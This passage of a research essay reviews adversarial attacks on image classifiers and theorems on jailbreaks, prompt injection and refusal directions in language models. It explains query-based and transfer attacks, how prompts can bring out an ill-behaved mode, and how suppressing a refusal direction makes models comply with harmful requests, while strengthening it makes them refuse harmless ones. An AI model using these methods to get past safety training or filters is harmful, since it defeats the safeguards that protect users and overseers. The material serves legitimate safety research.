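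These two measures worked well against attacks on the public model, but gave only limited protection against an attacker who knew about them. Such an attacker can train a surrogate with the same defence, and attacks built on that surrogate still transferred to the private model. Sitawarin and colleagues had warned that a well-financed attacker might get around PubDef with a privately trained surrogate. Nafez and colleagues therefore added training attacks that mix the gradients of the public and private models. This helped considerably against the informed attacker but gave up some protection against the simpler one. The full defence reduced the word error rate under attacks on the public model to 27.8%.

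For images, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) similarly found that attacks on defended models work better, on average, when the surrogate is also defended. A repair that covers the span of today's attacks can therefore become less effective once attackers learn of it and choose new surrogates.

### Blind and guided search

A red team that only wants to find a failure doesn't need to cover the region. If it tests at random, the number of tests it needs depends on the region's volume as a share of everything it might test. It needs about two tries on average to catch a network that fails on half of all inputs, and a hundred million to catch one that fails on one in a hundred million, even if both failing regions have the full dimension.

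Random changes of length 5 to our 7 also succeed about once in a hundred million tries, but a tester who can compute the gradient needs only one step along it.

Without access to the network's internals, the tester can estimate the gradient by brightening one pixel slightly, noting how the network's score changes, and repeating this for all 784 pixels. However, a rough estimate is enough. If the tester measures the slope of the loss in q random perpendicular directions out of n, they can construct the best step available to an attacker who controls only those q directions. By the relationship that Godfrey and colleagues found for such attackers, about 31 directions are enough for our 7. In general,

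q ≈ n × (distance to the boundary / budget)².

The number of measurements a guided search needs therefore grows in proportion to the ambient dimension, if the ratio of budget to boundary distance stays the same. At that ratio, a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values would take about 123 measurements and an ImageNet photograph about 6,000. The number of random tries a blind search needs grows exponentially with the dimension, and would already be more than 10²⁸ for the CIFAR-10 photograph.

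The formula also reduces to n/k, where k is the number of perpendicular adversarial changes on the tilted plane. A higher adversarial dimension makes the region harder to cover but a failure easier to find.

| Aim, for the 7 on the tilted plane | Cost |
|---|---|
| Find a failure using the gradient | One gradient calculation |
| Find a failure by estimating the gradient | About 32 queries, including one for the unaltered image |
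| Find a failure with random changes of length 5 | About 100 million tries |
| Cover the 25-dimensional span to within a distance of 1 | At least 34 million tests |
| Cover the whole failing region to within a distance of 1 | At least 10²³⁶ tests |

Real networks are nonlinear, and their scores may be noisy or hidden, so attackers often need more queries than this, but guided search still works well in practice. Sitawarin and colleagues used the Square attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that move the network's scores toward a wrong answer. It reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 96.3% to 36.6% with 100 queries per image, and to 0.2% with 1,000. The accuracy of a network defended only by PubDef was 8.8% after 1,000 queries.

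Hiding the scores makes an attack harder but not impossible. Another attack, using 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted label, fooled the undefended network with an average change of about 0.028 to each pixel value, slightly less than the usual limit of 8/255. The attack needed an average change of about 0.047 against PubDef and 0.154 against the best adversarially trained network.

Defenders can also make the feedback that guides an attack unreliable. When Sitawarin and colleagues added random noise to PubDef, its accuracy after 1,000 queries of the Square attack rose from 8.8% to 79.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about seven points. The noise presumably helped mainly by making it harder for the attacker to tell which changes were working, rather than by shrinking the failing region. A red team inside the company can switch the noise off and search with the gradient.

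### What else a bound on coverage requires

The covering bound becomes large only if the region is wide compared with the stated distance. When R is no larger than r, a single test at the centre covers the whole region, even in 3,060 dimensions. A region can also be wider in some directions than in others. For example, a 250-dimensional ellipsoid might extend 10r from its centre in five directions and only 0.01r in the rest. Covering it would take at least 100,000 tests, and 5 million would be more than enough, whereas a 250-dimensional ball of radius 10r would need at least 10²⁵⁰.

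The number of tests also grows with the number of separate regions. If a network has a thousand separate 25-dimensional regions of equal size, covering them all takes roughly a thousand times as many tests as covering one. Spanning them all might take 25,000 examples, if no two regions share a direction. That number is manageable, but the tester first has to find an example in each region, and measuring the dimension of one region doesn't show how many others exist.

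Curvature can greatly increase the number of examples needed to span a region. Suppose the cheque reader fails whenever a speck one pixel wide appears anywhere on the image of the 7. One number, the speck's position along a path through all the pixels, specifies each failing image, so the set has an intrinsic dimension of one. But specks on different pixels are perpendicular changes, so it takes 784 examples to span them all. An engineer who has seen just one could still fix the whole set by adding a filter that removes isolated specks. This repair works far beyond the span of the tested examples because the engineer has recognised what the failures have in common.

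Other repairs protect against little more than the attack that prompted them. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors after training against a single attack method. Training on PGD reduced that attack's success rate to 0.3% or less, but a simpler one-step gradient attack still succeeded up to 42.7% of the time. After training on the one-step attack, PGD succeeded up to 72% of the time. PubDef also used only PGD in training, but its protection extended to ten other methods.

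Tramèr and colleagues also trained a digit network against adversarial examples and measured how far its boundary was from that of an undefended one. In adversarial directions, the average gap grew from 0.32 to 0.63. An attacker using the undefended network as a surrogate has to move an image about 1.64 to cross that network's boundary and 0.63 further to cross the defended one's. The total is 2.27, less than half the budget of 5 at which they had counted the 25 dimensions.

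## Do the theorems about images carry over to jailbreaks?

Under the conditions of the theorems about images, most inputs lie close to one that fails. But a jailbreak doesn't have to be close to an ordinary prompt. The attacker can type something that resembles nothing the bank's customers have ever asked, so one failing prompt is enough, however far it is from ordinary ones.

A theorem about jailbreaks only has to show that there is a prompt that makes the model fail, so a theorem about images would prove more than necessary if it carried over. Since 2023, researchers have proved several such existence theorems for language models, mostly without using the geometry of the input space.

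### Tokens instead of pixels

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 0.01 but can change a token only by replacing it with another. The closest thing to a perturbation budget is a limit on the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ.

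A small enough change to an image of a 7 leaves the right answer the same, since a person still sees a 7. A small Hamming distance doesn't guarantee this for text. Swapping one token can turn a request to block a stolen card into a request to unblock it, while a jailbreak may add pages of text around a forbidden request without changing the request. As Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) point out in *Mission Impossible*, a reader can notice any change to a prompt, so it is hard to define a small attack.

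Most of the other assumptions fail for prompts too:

| Image theorem | What it assumes | Does this hold for prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes spread out over a cube or sphere, and a label for every input | No. Real text is extremely clustered, and a model can refuse |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator, whose output changes gradually | No. Text has to jump from one token to the next |
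| Gilmer and colleagues | Points spread evenly over two spheres, and some errors | Only the errors |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Some errors, and data for which small regions expand quickly | The errors do. The expansion is known for independent tokens, but real tokens depend on one another |

A rough calculation shows how badly the first assumption fails. Suppose each token of ordinary text is about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. A typical text of 1,000 tokens then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If all sequences of that length from a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹, so real text is about 10³⁶⁹⁹ times as dense as a uniform distribution. At that density, Shafahi and colleagues' formula for attackers who change a limited number of values guarantees nothing until the attacker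 may change about 2,900 tokens, which is more than the 1,000 in the text.

An image classifier can escape the theorem if it has the option to answer "don't know". The equivalent option for a language model, refusing, protects it even better, because a jailbreaker gains nothing from forcing a refusal.

### Changing 131 tokens out of 1,000

The theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* applies to any measure of distance, including Hamming distance. If the n values of an input are independent and the error rate is not tiny, an attacker can reach an error from almost any input by changing a number of values proportional to √n.

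McDiarmid's inequality gives a numerical bound for any quantity that depends on n independent values and changes by at most 1 when any one of them changes. The probability that the quantity falls t or more below its average is at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same bound applies to rising t or more above it.

Suppose each prompt consists of 1,000 independent tokens, and the assistant fails on one in a million such prompts. For each prompt, let D be the fewest tokens an attacker must change to reach a failing prompt. Changing one token alters D by at most 1, so the inequality applies.

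1. Failing prompts have D = 0. If the average of D is m, they are m below average, so their probability of 10⁻⁶ is at most exp(−2m²/1,000). This means that m is at most about 83.1.
2. The chance that D is 48 or more above its average is at most exp(−2 × 48²/1,000), or about 1%.
3. For 99% of prompts, D is therefore at most about 83 + 48 = 131.

In general, if a share μ of prompts fail, all but a share δ of prompts are within

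√(n/2) × (√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/δ))

tokens of a failing one. The inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use for sparse changes gives a similar answer, 136.

Cutting the assistant's failure rate a thousandfold, to one in a billion, raises the number of tokens an attacker may have to change only from 131 to about 150. Prompt length matters more. An attacker may have to change 41% of a 100-token prompt but only 1.3% of a 100,000-token one. Below about 17 tokens, the formula guarantees nothing because it allows the attacker to replace the whole prompt.

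These figures do not describe real prompts, because real tokens depend on one another. Suppose half of the bank's customers write in English and half in French, and the assistant fails on every French prompt but no English ones. If the tokens were independent, 99% of 1,000-token prompts would be within 66 token changes of a failing one. But turning an English prompt into a French one means changing nearly all of its tokens, so the English half of the prompts are far from any failure. The 99% figure also describes random lists of words, because independent tokens produce nonsense.

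The calculation also assumes that the attacker can change any tokens they choose, anywhere in the prompt. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a letter controls only the letter, and changing 131 tokens there may achieve nothing if the failure depends on the bank's own instructions. Nor does the calculation require the altered prompt to keep its meaning.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that attackers can also find the changes efficiently when the values are independent. *Computational Concentration of Measure* improves this result and mentions an extension to random processes, in which later values can depend on earlier ones. Such processes are closer to how people write, but the paper says that its attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for particular kinds of data, such as images or voice.

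### A model with an ill-behaved part

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the model's output instead. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved (P₋) and one well-behaved (P₊):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training can make it very small. A prompt s then changes the odds between the two sources:

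odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely to come from the ill-behaved source as from the well-behaved one. After three such sentences, the odds that the prompt came from the ill-behaved source are even. After five they are 10,000 to 1 in favor, and the model continues almost exactly as that source would.

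Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the ill-behaved source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. They also assume that each sentence it produces favours it over the well-behaved source by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Under these assumptions, some prompt of about

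(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. From experiments with Llama models, they suggest that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Even with the values least favourable to the attacker, and ε = 0.1, seven sentences are enough.

With common safeguards, a jailbreak prompt has to be longer, but it is still possible. If the developer places a safety instruction before the conversation, the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write enough to outweigh the model's own polite replies. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best, the prompt needs ln(n)/β more sentences, which is fewer than two for a thousand replies when β is 5.

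To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of a Llama 2 model to behave badly and used its text to prompt the safety-trained version. The safety-trained model began to imitate the copy after about three sentences, and a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours were mild, such as being disagreeable, and the copy was a stand-in for the ill-behaved part, because no one can extract that part from a real model. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it works for dangerous requests to current models.

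The theorem requires an ill-behaved source that would keep producing bad text indefinitely, something like a persistent bad character that a prompt can bring out. This is a much stronger assumption than the condition stated in the abstract, which is only that the behaviour has a "finite probability" of appearing. For example, an assistant that inserts a harmful sentence at random, once in a million sentences, whatever the user has typed, meets the abstract's condition. But it has no such source, and no prompt makes the behaviour more likely. Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character, so the assumption is plausible for some behaviours, but researchers would have to establish it for each one.

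The theorem has nevertheless become a standard reference. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, repeats the conclusion that merely weakening a bad behaviour cannot guarantee protection against jailbreaks, and counts it among the hard limits on safety.

### Geometry in the space of answers

Su and colleagues adapt the method of Shafahi and colleagues more directly. They split each prompt into a concept, such as a forbidden topic, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. They measure distance between the model's answers, which avoids the problem of measuring distance between prompts.

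Suppose the model can give n answers for a given concept, some of them harmful. The model assigns each answer a probability, and these n probabilities are the coordinates of a point in the space of answer distributions. The harmful zone is the part of this space where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. A jailbreak is a query that moves the model's point into that zone.

In a high-dimensional space of this kind, the safe zone can be tiny. If 100 of 1,001 possible answers are harmful and p is 5%, fewer than one in a billion evenly chosen points are safe. The reason is that an even choice gives the harmful answers about 10% of the probability and rarely strays far from that. Su and colleagues then assume that the attacker can move the point by a distance of up to ε towards the harmful zone. Their theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", gives the probability of success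 as at least

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a increases with the number of harmful answers. The factor γₛ is the peak density, relative to an even spread, of the models that training might produce, in the part of the safe zone the attacker cannot escape from. It has the same role as the peak density of a class in the image theorem.

The theorem also has the same weakness, because safety training does not choose points evenly. If every model that training might produce lies deep in the safe zone, γₛ is so large that the formula gives zero or less, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues state the condition that the models must not be concentrated in an "extremely safe area". The theorem assumes this condition holds, but a developer would want to know whether real models meet it.

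The result also depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker has some rewording that can move the answers towards harm by ε, but this assumption doesn't specify how large ε is for any real model. The model must also still be able to produce harmful answers after safety training. Su and colleagues support this by citing experiments in which other researchers got harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing how they sampled the output.

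In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much protection safety training provides. They compare two hypothetical models, one trained purely to be harmful and one that starts as the safe model and is then pushed towards harm. The "Safety-Net" is the difference between the two models' average harmfulness scores. A small difference means the safe model is easy to corrupt.

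They prove that this difference is at most

max(U − S) − min(U − S),

where U is an answer's score for harmfulness, S is its score for safety, and the maximum and minimum are over all answers. This limits how much protection a model can have, but doesn't show that it has any. In the simplest case they suggest, U is just −S, and the limit becomes twice the full range of S. But two averages on the same scale can never differ by more than the range of that scale, so in this case the theorem adds nothing. In their proof-of-concept experiments, the measure was correlated with attack success, which may make it useful in practice, but the theorem does not prove that jailbreaks are inevitable.

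### Some input for every output

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that almost all GPT-style transformers can produce every possible output, however they were trained. The proof depends on a common design feature.

Many layers in these networks rescale their input to a standard size, apply a function to the result and add the original input back. Because the rescaled input has a limited size, the function can shift the original input only by a limited amount. In one dimension, such a layer computes x plus a bounded, continuous quantity. As x runs from very negative to very positive, so does the output, and it must pass through every value in between. A theorem from topology extends this to more dimensions.

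The inputs in the proof are arbitrary lists of numbers, whereas a user can enter only the lists that stand for tokens. For any given length, there are finitely many of these lists, with gaps between them, and the input that produces a given output may fall in a gap. Jiang and Haghtalab also say that the result does not guarantee that anyone can find the input with a feasible amount of computation. Finally, an input that produces a harmful text may already contain it, and an attacker who pastes in a dangerous document for the model to repeat learns nothing from the output.

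Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, begin by arguing that harmful answers remain possible if safety training only makes them less likely and never reduces their probability to zero. They do remain possible in the usual design, because its final step gives every token a probability above zero. But the same step gives a positive probability to every possible text, including a thousand random words, so the argument doesn't distinguish a one-in-ten risk from one that would not occur in the lifetime of the universe.

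Dutt and colleagues therefore measured how much harmful output remains after filtering. They put several kinds of filter around a range of current models and let each filter use more and more queries to choose a safe reply. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. However, they identified harmful output by keywords, which can count a harmless answer as harmful because it mentions a dangerous subject. Part of the remaining rate may therefore be measurement error.

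### Limits on filters

Other theorems concern the filters and rules that developers place around a model. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that judging an output by its meaning can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If the bank's assistant writes computer programs, for example, no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless, because no general method can determine from the code of every program what it will eventually do. A filter can still be safe if it blocks every program it cannot verify, but it will also block some harmless ones.

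They also describe attacks that combine several permissible answers into an impermissible one. A red team that judges answers one at a time would miss these attacks, since no single prompt counts as a failure. The image theorems don't cover this case because they treat failure as a property of individual inputs.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims more generally that any finite set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompt through. This is presumably the argument from mathematical logic that Cox's June newsletter takes up. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem about program length. For a large enough number n, no checker can prove, for any particular prompt, that every program that outputs it is longer than n, even though this is true of infinitely many prompts.

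But a guardrail only has to determine whether to block a prompt, not the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A rule that blocks every prompt containing a certain word is easy to apply correctly, even though the checker still can't prove the statement about program length. So the unprovable truth is a fact about program length, not a harmful prompt that gets through. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has another gap. In one of its two cases, the statement is false, so the checker is right not to verify it, but the proof counts this as a success for the theorem.

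Vassilev also observes that models now accept such long inputs that no organisation could test every possible prompt. Counting is enough to show this, without formal logic, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. But a tester can often learn about many prompts by trying one.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They prove, with proofs checked by computer, that no wrapper can meet three conditions at once:

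- Similar prompts receive similar rewrites (continuity).
- The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Every prompt is safe after rewriting.

Suppose the danger score rises steadily from 0 to 1 along a line of prompts, and a score below 0.5 counts as safe. The wrapper leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe. The theorem guarantees only this borderline failure, which may be harmless. A further theorem shows that clearly unsafe prompts also get past the wrapper if the score rises steeply enough beyond the threshold.

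The line is continuous, but real prompts are separate sequences of tokens, so a wrapper can replace one prompt and leave its nearest neighbour unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for separate prompts, in which a completely safe wrapper has to turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter does this whenever it swaps a forbidden request for a harmless one, so this version doesn't prevent a wrapper from being safe.

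In their experiment, Bhatt and colleagues sorted prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo into 82 grid cells, 66 of them unsafe. A simulated wrapper that could move a prompt by one cell left 55 cells unsafe, and one that could move it by eight cells left none unsafe. The theorem does not rule out this success because the wrappers were not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues also say that their results do not cover blocklists, output filters or changes to the model's training.

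Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, address prompt injection. A language model turns the developer's instructions and a stranger's letter into the same kind of numbers and processes them together. If someone tried to tell from these numbers whether a piece of text came from the instructions or the letter, with each equally likely, the lowest possible error rate would be

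½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of numbers, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A distance of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%.

For single words, the overlap is obvious, because "help" has the same representation wherever it appears. Deeper in the network, the representation also depends on position and context, which could in principle separate the two sources. Pant and colleagues assume that this separation is never complete. They add that training on finitely many examples cannot ensure that a model responds the same way to every possible encoding of a request.

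The second argument comes closest to the claim that no red team can test everything. It is correct if the model has to learn each encoding separately. But a program that converts all lookalike characters to ordinary letters handles every such spelling at once, including untested ones. Pant and colleagues also exclude systems in which a separate program decides whether the model may use a tool, so their result is mainly an argument for such systems.

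### What the existence of jailbreaks leaves open

| Result | Main condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | The model contains a persistently ill-behaved source of text | Some fairly short prompt brings it out |
| Su and colleagues | Models are not concentrated deep in the safe zone, and rewording can move the answers | Some rewording probably succeeds |
| Beetham and colleagues | Scores for harm and safety | An upper limit on protection |
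| Jiang and Haghtalab | Inputs can be any lists of numbers | Some input produces each output |
| Dutt and colleagues | Training and filters never reduce harmful probability to zero | Some harmful probability remains |
| Glukhov and colleagues | The filter judges meaning | No filter is right in every case |
| Vassilev | A finite set of guardrails | Some statement about program length has no proof |
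| Bhatt and colleagues | A continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged | At least a borderline failure remains |
| Pant and colleagues | Instructions and data share one representation | No guarantee against prompt injection |

None of these results limits the share of failures that a red team can find. Jailbreaks exist for an assistant that fails only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and also for one that fails in a thousand unrelated ways. A red team might find the first assistant's only flaw in an afternoon, but still be finding new flaws in the second after a year.

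Some of the theorems contain probabilities, but a red team couldn't report them as coverage. In Su and colleagues' theorem, the probability is over the models that training might produce, and in McDiarmid's inequality it is over random word lists. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to show that most sufficiently long prompts from the ill-behaved source will work. With the values they measured for disagreeableness, at least 90% of such prompts would succeed once they were longer than about five sentences. But neither attackers nor red teams can draw prompts directly from that source.

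That extension, if its assumptions hold, is encouraging for red teams. If most prompts of a certain kind succeed, a team with a reasonable imitation of the ill-behaved source will find a failure quickly, as Wolf and colleagues did with their retrained copy. Their theorem implies that removing the behaviour is the hard part, because weakening it only makes the necessary prompt slightly longer.

### The cost of a model that cannot fail

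No jailbreak can elicit an output that the model never produces. If the bank's assistant answers every message with "I can't help with that", no prompt can extract anything else. The theorems are consistent with this. Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires the weight α of the ill-behaved source to be positive, and for this assistant it would be zero. Su and colleagues assume that the model does not give the same reply to everything. Bhatt and colleagues note that a wrapper that replaces every prompt with one fixed safe prompt would be completely safe, but would give everyone the same response. The bank's assistant would also satisfy Pant and colleagues' security condition, provided it never used a tool or wrote to its memory.

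So the theorems show at most that certain kinds of useful model cannot be perfectly safe, not that a safe model is impossible. How much usefulness a developer must give up depends on the task. The bank could let its assistant choose only from 200 replies that staff have written and checked. No prompt could then make it write instructions for a weapon, but it could still choose the wrong reply, and it could not explain a fee that the staff had not thought of. This may be acceptable for a bank, but a programming assistant restricted to 200 replies would be nearly useless.

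Developers can also give up a little helpfulness for partial protection against jailbreaks. Su and colleagues changed a standard method of safety training so that it no longer kept the model close to its earlier behaviour on harmful requests. Across eleven kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 42% with the standard method to 37% on one benchmark, and from 28% to 21% on another. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell from 6.8 to 6.6, which was still above the 6.3 it had scored before either kind of safety training.

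When an agent acts on a customer's behalf, the bank can restrict its actions instead of its words. If a separate program blocks any payment the customer has not confirmed, a successful prompt injection can make the agent request a payment but not carry it out. But the customer then has to confirm every payment, including the routine ones the agent was supposed to handle alone.

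## Has the dimension of jailbreaks been measured?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have measured the dimension of the set of prompts that successfully jailbreak any language model, which is the set a red team would have to cover. "The dimension of jailbreaks" could also refer to the dimension of the internal activity that determines whether a model refuses or obeys, and nearly all the published figures are for this second quantity. The theorems about jailbreaks show at most that some prompt works, so the number of prompts that work, and the number of independent ways they vary, must be measured.

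### One internal number and 10²⁸ prompts

A toy assistant shows how much the two quantities can differ. It reads prompts of exactly 100 words, each either "please" or "now". It counts the pleases and obeys a forbidden request if there are at least 60. Its decision depends only on that count, so the mechanism has a dimension of one.

About 3.6 × 10²⁸ prompts pass this test, or 2.8% of all possible prompts. A finite set of texts has dimension zero in the ordinary geometric sense, because nobody can move through it continuously. We can instead count free yes-or-no choices, since k of them give 2ᵏ different texts. The toy assistant has about as many jailbreaks as 95 free choices would give, out of a possible 100. By this measure, the set of jailbreaks has nearly full dimension.

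The jailbreaks also vary. One may have its 60 pleases at the start and another at the end, so that they differ in 80 of their 100 words. A red team would need at least 1.8 × 10¹⁵ tests for pointwise coverage to within ten word changes. Yet a red team that typed random prompts would find a jailbreak after about 35 tries, and an engineer who knew that the number of pleases mattered could catch every jailbreak by checking that count.

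Huge numbers of different prompts can produce the same count. The internal dimension doesn't determine how many prompts work. If the toy assistant obeyed only when all 100 words were "please", its mechanism would still have one dimension, but only one prompt would work.

### Forcing an exact reply

An early attempt to relate dimensions to attacks on language models measured how much of the input an attacker has to control in order to dictate the output. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, let an attacker add any numbers to the activations of the first few tokens, just after the model had converted them from text. The attacker's goal was to make the model continue with a particular sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence the attacker could force half of the time, t, grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker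 controlled, a:

t = κa.

For a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models, κ (kappa) was about 128, so controlling a single token's activations was enough to dictate about 128 tokens of output.

Fort then compared the attacker's input with the output it controlled, measuring both in bits. In the smallest Pythia model, each token's activations consist of 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits. By changing one token's activations, the attacker could control about 24 output tokens, each worth 15.6 bits because the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. The attacker therefore needed about 22 bits of input for each bit of output. This ratio ranged from 15 to 25 across the five Pythia models. It was 27, 29 and 49 for three models from other families, so it varies more than the Pythia results alone suggest.

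Ordinary users can choose only tokens, so Fort also tried attacking the smallest model by replacing tokens. A search that tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn needed about eight input tokens for each output token it forced. That is 8.3 bits of input per bit of output, compared with 21.7 for activations. An attacker controls far fewer bits by choosing a token than by changing its activations, so token attacks are much weaker per position. Fort takes the rough agreement between the two ratios as support for a geometric theory, in which models are vulnerable because attackers control more input dimensions than they need to determine the output.

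In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the linear law implies that an attacker needs to control about 16 of one token's 2,048 activation values to force one chosen output token. This figure is an extrapolation from experiments in which the attacker controlled larger shares of the values. By the slicing rule that Fort and colleagues had applied to image classes, the activations that produce the chosen token then form a region of about 2,032 dimensions (2,048 minus 16). As with the image classes, the attacker could change the values by any amount, so the region may extend far from any activations that real text produces.

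None of these models was an assistant trained to refuse. A jailbreaker also has an easier task than Fort's attacker, because many different answers would satisfy a forbidden request, whereas Fort required one exact sequence. The experiments measure control over a model's output in general. Later work looked for the activity involved in refusal itself.

### From one refusal direction to cones

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other. The difference defines a direction in the space of activations. They repeated this at several layers and token positions and kept the direction that had the most effect on refusal with the fewest side effects.

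In every model, weakening this one direction made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused, while strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the physical benefits of yoga. The size of the effect depended on context. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction in Llama 2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, but with only 22.6% when the developer's default instructions came before the request.

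One direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only one that does. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for whole cones of directions. An N-dimensional cone consists of all the mixtures

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions and the weights λ are zero or positive, but not all zero. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal in both senses and leave the model's answers to harmless requests largely unchanged. The adversarial changes around handwritten digits form a cone of the same kind.

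Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest directions became less effective as the dimension increased, but more slowly in the larger Qwen models, whose activations have more values per token. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect on refusal grew with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off.

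A five-dimensional cone could come from a single mechanism. Suppose a model refused whenever its activations reached far enough along one direction. Five perpendicular directions could each lie about 63 degrees from it, and pushing the activations along any of the five would make refusal more likely. In the same way, a single gradient produces 25 perpendicular adversarial changes on the tilted plane.

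Wollschläger and colleagues showed that suppressing one direction often weakened another in later layers, even when the two were perpendicular. They therefore defined a stricter condition, "representational independence", which two directions meet if suppressing either one leaves the other's alignment with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to have less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, four or more of them together had a stronger effect than the direction of Arditi and colleagues. These independent directions are better evidence for several mechanisms than the dimension of the cone is. However, the search used the same target replies for every direction, so it may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of reply.

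They also tested whether text alone can change the activity along these directions, since an attacker who types prompts cannot edit activations. Computer-generated additions to harmful requests reduced the activity along one of the independent directions, and 36% of those prompts succeeded as jailbreaks.

### Why the answer can be one and also five

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines "steering dimensionality" as the smallest number of dimensions needed to reliably produce and suppress a behaviour, such that adding more makes little difference. For refusals of harmful requests, it was one in both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well.

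This is compatible with the five-dimensional cones, because Wang and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient set of directions, while Wollschläger and colleagues look for the largest set in which every direction works.

The result also depends on the reason for the refusal. When an instruction told the models to decline every request, including harmless ones, even five dimensions did not fully control the behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that their directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Pushing a model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that activations during mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread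 over more dimensions than those during refusals of harmful ones. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports subspaces of several dimensions in the newer Qwen 3 reasoning models as well.

Training can change the dimension. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the low dimension in one small model, OLMo 2 1B, to training examples whose refusals begin with the same few words. More varied openings can spread the changes made by training over more dimensions, which makes refusal harder to remove by tampering with the model's activations.

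### Eight components out of 2,560

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) applies similar methods to prompt injection. Most of its attacks come directly from the user instead of from a planted document. The main model, Qwen3-4B, played a customer service assistant for an invented company and received 300 queries, including open attacks, attacks disguised in a story, and harmless questions.

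To find which layers determine whether the model obeys an attack, they started with runs in which it had obeyed. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the prompt's last token with the average from runs in which the model had resisted, then let the model continue. The flip rate is the share of these runs in which the model now resisted. Replacements in the first half of the network had little effect. The flip rate rose sharply from layer 19 of 36 and peaked at layer 24.

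The activations at that point consist of 2,560 numbers. Wen and colleagues tested how many dimensions matter by replacing only the part of the activations that lies along the k perpendicular directions in which the activations varied most.

| Flip rate by model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 33.3% | 63.1% | 81.0% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
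| 14B | 54.3% | 74.1% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 87.7% |
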